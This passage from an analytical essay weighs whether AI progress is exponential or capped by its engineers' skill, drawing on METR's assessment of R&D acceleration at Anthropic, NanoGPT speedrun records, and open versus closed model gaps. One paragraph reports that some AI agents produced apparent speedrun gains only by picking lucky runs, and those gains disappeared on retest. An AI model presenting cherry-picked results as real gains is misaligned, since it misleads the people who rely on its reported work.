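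OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a reason to share that doubt. He notes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years and thinks AI could find many of them as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His argument is plausible because an agent that can cheaply test thousands of candidates doesn't need better judgement than a good researcher to find an overlooked idea. But each test of a pretraining idea takes compute, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

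### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The success rates describe individual tasks, but the exponential claim depends on whether AI help makes the models themselves improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw test results for unreleased models, along with data on compute, headcount, code and spending on agents.

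The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates an overall speed-up of roughly two times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That estimate also draws on the other evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. If that is right and progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI has contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without it. This estimate is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

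METR considers a large acceleration surprising in principle. Improvements become harder to find and progress depends on growth in compute, so a company needs much more of some input to go faster. METR doesn't think that input was training compute, which makes AI labour an obvious candidate. But Anthropic's redactions removed most of the positive evidence from the full report. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagrees about it.

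Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI speeds up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". His reasons for secrecy are reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's judgement about the most important part of the argument.

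Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company.

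### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's result depends a good deal on how it analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses. With models from all developers included, it is 1.4 times. METR suggests that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with those companies misleading.

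Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Catching up could explain a fast rise to the frontier, but not progress beyond it. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI is now 8 points above GPT-6 Astra's, a lead of about seven months at the usual 14 points a year.

OpenAI's data are a better reason for doubt. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 1.17 times as fast, even though agent use at OpenAI grew 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. If agents alone could double a company's progress, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect. Anthropic may have better agents or use them better, but the difference is large.

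Imas and Garicano, the economists who emphasise spending, leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI, as Naam notes. Higher spending and help from AI overlap as explanations because companies spend money on AI labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, probably more than many of these researchers earn in salary. An economist could correctly count this as higher spending, and METR could correctly count it as help from AI.

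AECI may also overstate the speed-up because it concentrates on tasks whose answers can be checked. If models improved twice as fast at programming and mathematics but no faster at judging research ideas, the index would mainly reflect the progress in programming and mathematics. METR lists this among its reasons for caution, but says the index has also sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects grew.

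### How much help a doubling requires

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers' productivity has to rise much more than twofold for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic investigation and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Suppose more compute and better software each multiply effective compute by four every year, so each supplies two doublings, for a total of four. To get eight doublings a year with compute growing as before, software has to supply six, three times as many. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If software progress is proportional to √(labour × compute for experiments) and that compute doesn't change, tripling the progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is about 4 to 9 times.

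One estimate of how much AI helps comes from OpenAI, which asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6).

| Basis of the estimate | Researcher's output | Software progress | Overall progress |
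|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's headcount question | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times |
| Eight times the code, if coding is half the work | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Cotra's upper figure | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic's polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The first row closely matches the 1.17 from OpenAI's index, and the last closely matches METR's estimate for Anthropic. This may be a coincidence, since the split between compute and software is invented and the surveys are weak evidence. Still, a company can apparently use agents heavily and get only a modest speed-up.

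Cotra thinks the necessary gain at Anthropic is now closer to tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed outside, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. If a fifth of a researcher's work still took as long as before, even an infinitely fast agent couldn't make the researcher more than five times as productive. METR was told that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with only a few signs that it will make larger independent contributions. With AI mostly assisting people, a tenfold gain is possible only if very little of the work still has to wait for a person.

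Cotra nevertheless concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic says it may reach the threshold very soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

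### When better software speeds up the next improvement

For growth to keep accelerating, and not just double its pace once, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner.

In a simple model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

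If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long. If r is ½, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes six months, efficiency would double in these months:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| r = 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| r = ½ | 6 | 18 | 42 | 90 | 186 |

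If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and at r = 2 infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows, even though AI systems do all the research and keep getting better at it. The engineers' skill doesn't appear in the model, because r depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r from past progress. It uses a doubling time of six months for software efficiency, a compromise between about eight months for training language models and about four for running them. For r to be 1 or less, research effort would also have had to double at least every six months, or grow at least fourfold each year. Forethought measures effort by the number of researchers, finds that this number probably grew more slowly,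 and concludes that r is probably above 1.

The number of researchers is a questionable measure of research effort, because compute for experiments grew as well. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every two years, compute for experiments doubled every six months, and the two count equally. Research effort then doubled 1.25 times a year, the average of 0.5 and 2. Since software efficiency doubled twice a year, r is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Counting only the researchers would give an r of 4.

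An r of 1.6 might not be enough for progress to accelerate if the number of chips is fixed. Twice as many AI researchers with no extra compute for experiments get only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as much research done. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 9% longer than the last, so growth would gradually slow. But Forethought points out that better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips could run twice as many experiments after each doubling, each doubling would take 23% less time than the last. The same past data can therefore support an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how many more experiments researchers can run on the same chips.

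The other main obstacle Forethought identifies is the time it takes to train a new model. In the first row of the table, the fourth doubling takes about two months, and a frontier training run can last longer. Companies could shorten their runs or improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and Forethought thinks these workarounds could be enough to let growth accelerate anyway.

This feedback can't reach full strength while people still have to do part of the research. Progress would speed up as agents took over the other parts, then settle at a new, faster rate. Better engineers would raise that rate, so their skill would limit how fast the models improved, but not how capable they could become.

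## Evidence that would tell the two claims apart

Engineering skill could set the pace of AI progress or put a ceiling on it, and for years the two would look much the same on a chart. To tell them apart, people have to say in advance which results would prove them wrong. Here are four tests on which the exponential claim and the author-limit claim could fail:

| Test | Exponential claim predicts | Author-limit claim predicts | Has anyone run it? |
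|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the code, raise compute | Gains continue, though perhaps too slowly without better code | Gains stop near the authors' level | Partly, with small models and statistical comparisons |
| Keep the hardware and the target, change the authors | Nothing definite | Results follow the authors' skill, and AI authors can't beat the best people | Yes, in the NanoGPT speedrun, but it mostly measures speed |
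| Look for a bend where a system passes its authors | No bend there | Growth flattens there | Yes in board games, barely in AI research |
| Register a forecast, then score it | A named quantity grows by a stated factor | A named quantity levels off at a stated value | Yes for growth curves, hardly for an author limit |

### More compute for the same code

AlphaZero passed the first test in chess, since its code stayed the same while its play improved from random moves to far above any person's. The evidence for language models is less direct. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) used training code developed for a model with 124 million weights to train one with 1.5 billion. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's code. The code still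 worked at twelve times the size, but both models were far less capable than the people who wrote it, so a ceiling near human ability wouldn't have shown up.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They separated the effect of compute from those of the developer and the release period. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would reach 69%, or 83% with a hundred times the compute. Compute for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and this alone could account for their entire improvement.

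That counts against a low ceiling, but Mertens and colleagues didn't hold the code fixed, because a company's code changes from one model to the next. Even after they controlled for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

If gains stopped, the cause could be a shortage of data or a faulty test rather than the programmers. To find out, better engineers could rework the code while the data and compute stayed the same. If the results then started improving again, the code had been the obstacle.

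### New authors for the same machine

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that comes close to this. Entrants have to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, in as little time as possible. They may change almost anything except the text, and each record builds on the published code of the previous one. These are some of the records that Jordan and colleagues list:

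| Record | Date | Minutes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Starting code by Karpathy and others |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new method for adjusting the weights |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, a newly released library feature |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and to the optimizer, the part that adjusts the weights |
| 25 | July 2025 | 2.90 | A newer version of PyTorch, the library the code uses |
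| 32 | September 2025 | 2.63 | Faster communication between chips and other changes, with an AI system |
| 41 | October 2025 | 2.35 | A variant of Muon |

By March 2026, the time was down to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the starting code, according to METR (2026). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gain equals about a year and a half of progress. This is fair evidence for the view that engineers matter.

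Most of the gain came in the first eight months, when the time fell 15-fold. Over the next 14 months it only halved. METR, which classified the records with the help of an AI coding agent, explains that the early entrants were mostly catching up with published research. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made the program 6.7 times faster, ideas adapted from earlier work made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Much of the work was fairly easy. Switching to FlexAttention cut the time by 30%, although it mainly meant moving the program to a feature somebody else had built.

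Better ideas about learning seem to have mattered more than better engineering, at least in the second half of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes. The ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved about nine.

The later entrants didn't have to be geniuses either. In a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, the halving since January 2025 would have taken roughly 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. The estimate is very uncertain, but the work needed for each gain doesn't seem to have risen much, which surprised METR.

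Newcomers to the contest inherit everything their predecessors did, so it doesn't cleanly replace one author with another. It also can't reveal a ceiling, because every record reaches the same loss and better code only gets there sooner. A contest with a fixed time and no target would be more informative. In Karpathy's NanoChat autoresearch task, entrants have five minutes on a single chip to reach the lowest loss they can. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system lowered the best result from 0.937 to 0.911 bits per byte of text. Recursive calculates that the previous best program needs about 1.3 times as much training time as its own to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. This result can therefore also be expressed as time saved, and it doesn't establish that the weaker program had a ceiling.

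### AI systems as the new authors

If the author-limit claim is true, AI systems should do no better at this contest than the best people. By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an AI system and a person. METR judged all four to be real improvements, but none deep. One of the systems, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much human guidance the systems had or how many attempts failed.

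METR therefore ran its own agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs, because the agents had only selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, but people became better value after at most about $3,000 of spending. The same amount spent on people buys an improvement of a little over 1%. METR says its setup probably wasted money on experiments.

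The company Prime Intellect came closest to a proper exchange of authors, on a version of the contest that counts training steps and mainly allows changes to the optimizer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gave 18 models the same starting code, eight chips each and no internet access, in 153 runs. People had lowered the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600:

| Author | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of the human gain |
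|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5's best run was the longest, at almost nine days, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal budgets. The models mostly had the same ideas. The stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a crash caused by their own bug.

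So the author's skill made a big difference on the same hardware, as we'd expect if the author-limit claim is true. If it is, AI authors also shouldn't be able to beat the best people, but the evidence on that is mixed. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 10,000 runs to bring the record down to 2,930 steps in May, when the human best was 2,990. The later human record of 2,600 is much better, though the people who set it may have used AI tools. On the main contest, Recursive says its system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. These AI wins are small, and none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, but most human records didn't involve one either.

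### The gap between closed and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Mostly different engineers build the leading open-weight models and the leading closed ones, so the gap between them is a natural experiment on whether particular engineers matter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 ECI points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the two figures don't quite agree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of IKEA furniture assembly.

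If a weaker team's skill put a ceiling on its models, those models would stop improving and the lag would keep growing. Instead both groups have kept improving, and Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. This looks like a delay. Whether weaker engineers caused the delay is much harder to say, because the two groups also differ in compute:

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
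|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5 August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

OpenAI released an open model and a closed one, GPT-5, in the same week. They were 9 points apart, slightly more than the average gap between open and closed models. Both came from the same company, so a gap this large can occur without a difference in engineers. GPT-5 probably had about 13 times as much training compute, and OpenAI also chose how good a model to give away.

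Unequal compute makes the open-weight teams look worse than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. But Moonshot's engineers also had more time and a proven example to follow, so this result doesn't necessarily show that they are better than OpenAI's.

Copying has the opposite effect. Open-weight teams can read published methods, hire people from rival companies and train on the answers of closed models. A team that does so benefits from its rivals' engineering work, so the lag understates how far behind it would be on its own. Tuning to well-known tests could also shrink the measured gap, and closed companies shrink it by holding back their newest models for a while.

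Mertens and colleagues adjusted for compute and still found large differences between developers. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. But the study counts good data and training on another model's answers as part of a developer's advantage, along with good engineering, so these numbers don't isolate programmers' skill. A fair comparison of skill would give two teams the same data and compute and keep each from seeing the other's models.

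### A bend at the authors' own level

The author-limit claim also predicts where growth should slow down. If programmers can't build anything better than themselves, machine performance should flatten around their own level, even if it rose steeply before. Testing this requires a scale that measures both the programmers and their system, and that extends well above the programmers' level. Chess ratings meet both conditions, and chess programs kept gaining points as they passed first their programmers and then the world champion.

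Outside games, a slowdown near human level could have several causes, because a model's engineers, the people whose writing it learned from and the people who grade its answers may all be about equally good at a task. A better test would use a subject in which their skill differs, such as medicine, which most AI engineers know little about. If a model's medical skill levelled off around that of a typical engineer, that would be good evidence for the author-limit claim. If it levelled off around that of good doctors, the training text or the graders would be a likelier cause.

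A defender can answer that the engineers' skill at building AI matters, not their medical knowledge. Then the test should use AI research itself, where models are only now coming close to the people who build them. They are barely adequate at METR's judgement tasks, and in Prime Intellect's contest the best model needed 5% more steps than the best human program. If the next few generations of models all stopped just short of the human record, that would be the bend that the author-limit claim predicts.

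The number of steps can't fall forever, so progress in the contest could slow for everybody. To check for this, a good human team would also have to continue from the same program for a few months. If they kept finding improvements that the models couldn't, the contest itself wouldn't be the cause of the slowdown.

### Forecasts with a scale and a date

The fairest test is a forecast published before the models exist, because any curve is easy to explain afterward. The exponential claim needs a stated growth rate. A time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach about 400 hours a year later if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 130 hours if it doubled every seven. A result of 130 hours would refute the faster forecast and confirm the slower one, but a forecast of only "exponential growth" would fit either 130 or 400 hours.

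The forecast also has to specify the set of tasks and what happens if METR replaces that set, as it has done more than once. Ge and colleagues published an S-curve forecast that later models disproved. Their forecast was specific enough to be disproved, unlike most predictions that AI progress will soon stall.

Forecasts that give probabilities for ranges of scores are better than forecasts of a single number. Suppose one forecaster expects the best ECI score to keep rising by 14 points a year, from 174 in November 2026 to 188 a year later, and gives a 60% chance to a score between 183 and 193. Another forecaster thinks AI is close to a limit set by its programmers' skill. He gives that range a 10% chance and puts most of the remaining probability below 180. If the score turns out to be 187, the first forecaster will have given the correct range six times the probability that the second did.

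That would be strong evidence against his forecast, though he could still believe in a limit at 250. To test the author-limit claim itself, and not just one guess about where the limit is, he would have to explain in advance why it should be near 180. This is difficult with the ECI because nobody has established which score matches the engineers' own skill. A contest such as the speedrun, where people and machines do the same job, is a better test.

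### How far one result should move a reader

The ratio in that example is what a reader needs for updating a belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for this, is

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

Take the strict version of the author-limit claim, that machines level off near the ability of good engineers, and a reader who thinks it is as likely to be true as false. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each row starts again from 50%:

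| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Odds multiply by | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another benchmark record | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| AI authors clearly beat the best human code in a contest named beforehand | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 14% |
| Two years without progress while compute grows 16-fold | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Better engineers rewrite the code, and models pass a level that more compute had not got them past | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |

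Another AI performance record should lower a reader's confidence in the claim that programmers' skill limits AI by about one percentage point, because people on both sides expected it. AI can improve for a long time before it reaches a ceiling, so a record is only slightly less likely if the claim is true, since AI might already have reached that ceiling. If a looser version of the claim puts the ceiling far above today's models, a record is equally likely whether or not that version is true, so it isn't evidence either way.

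About 13 such records would halve the odds if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because one strong new model can set records on a dozen tests in the same week. Each record is also weak evidence for exponential growth, since people who expect linear growth or an S-curve also expect scores to rise for now.

Long stagnation would be much better evidence for the author-limit claim. It would have to affect several companies and show up on sound tests where higher scores were still possible, while compute kept growing. Even then, a shortage of good data could produce the same result, so the table lists a 10% chance of stagnation if the claim is false. A reader who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, instead of 50%, would only raise that to 36% after seeing such stagnation.

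The result in the last row would help rule out the data shortage. Suppose that after those two years a stronger team rewrote the training code, and models trained on the old data and hardware went well past the old level. If the last row's probabilities still apply after the stagnation, the odds rise by a factor of 5 × 4 = 20. A reader who began at 50% would move to 95%, and one who began at 10% would move to 69%. The speedrun's 31-fold gain doesn't count as such a jump, because nobody had found a level that the old code couldn't reach with more time. Similar gains would count if they happened at several companies, each time after more compute had failed to help.
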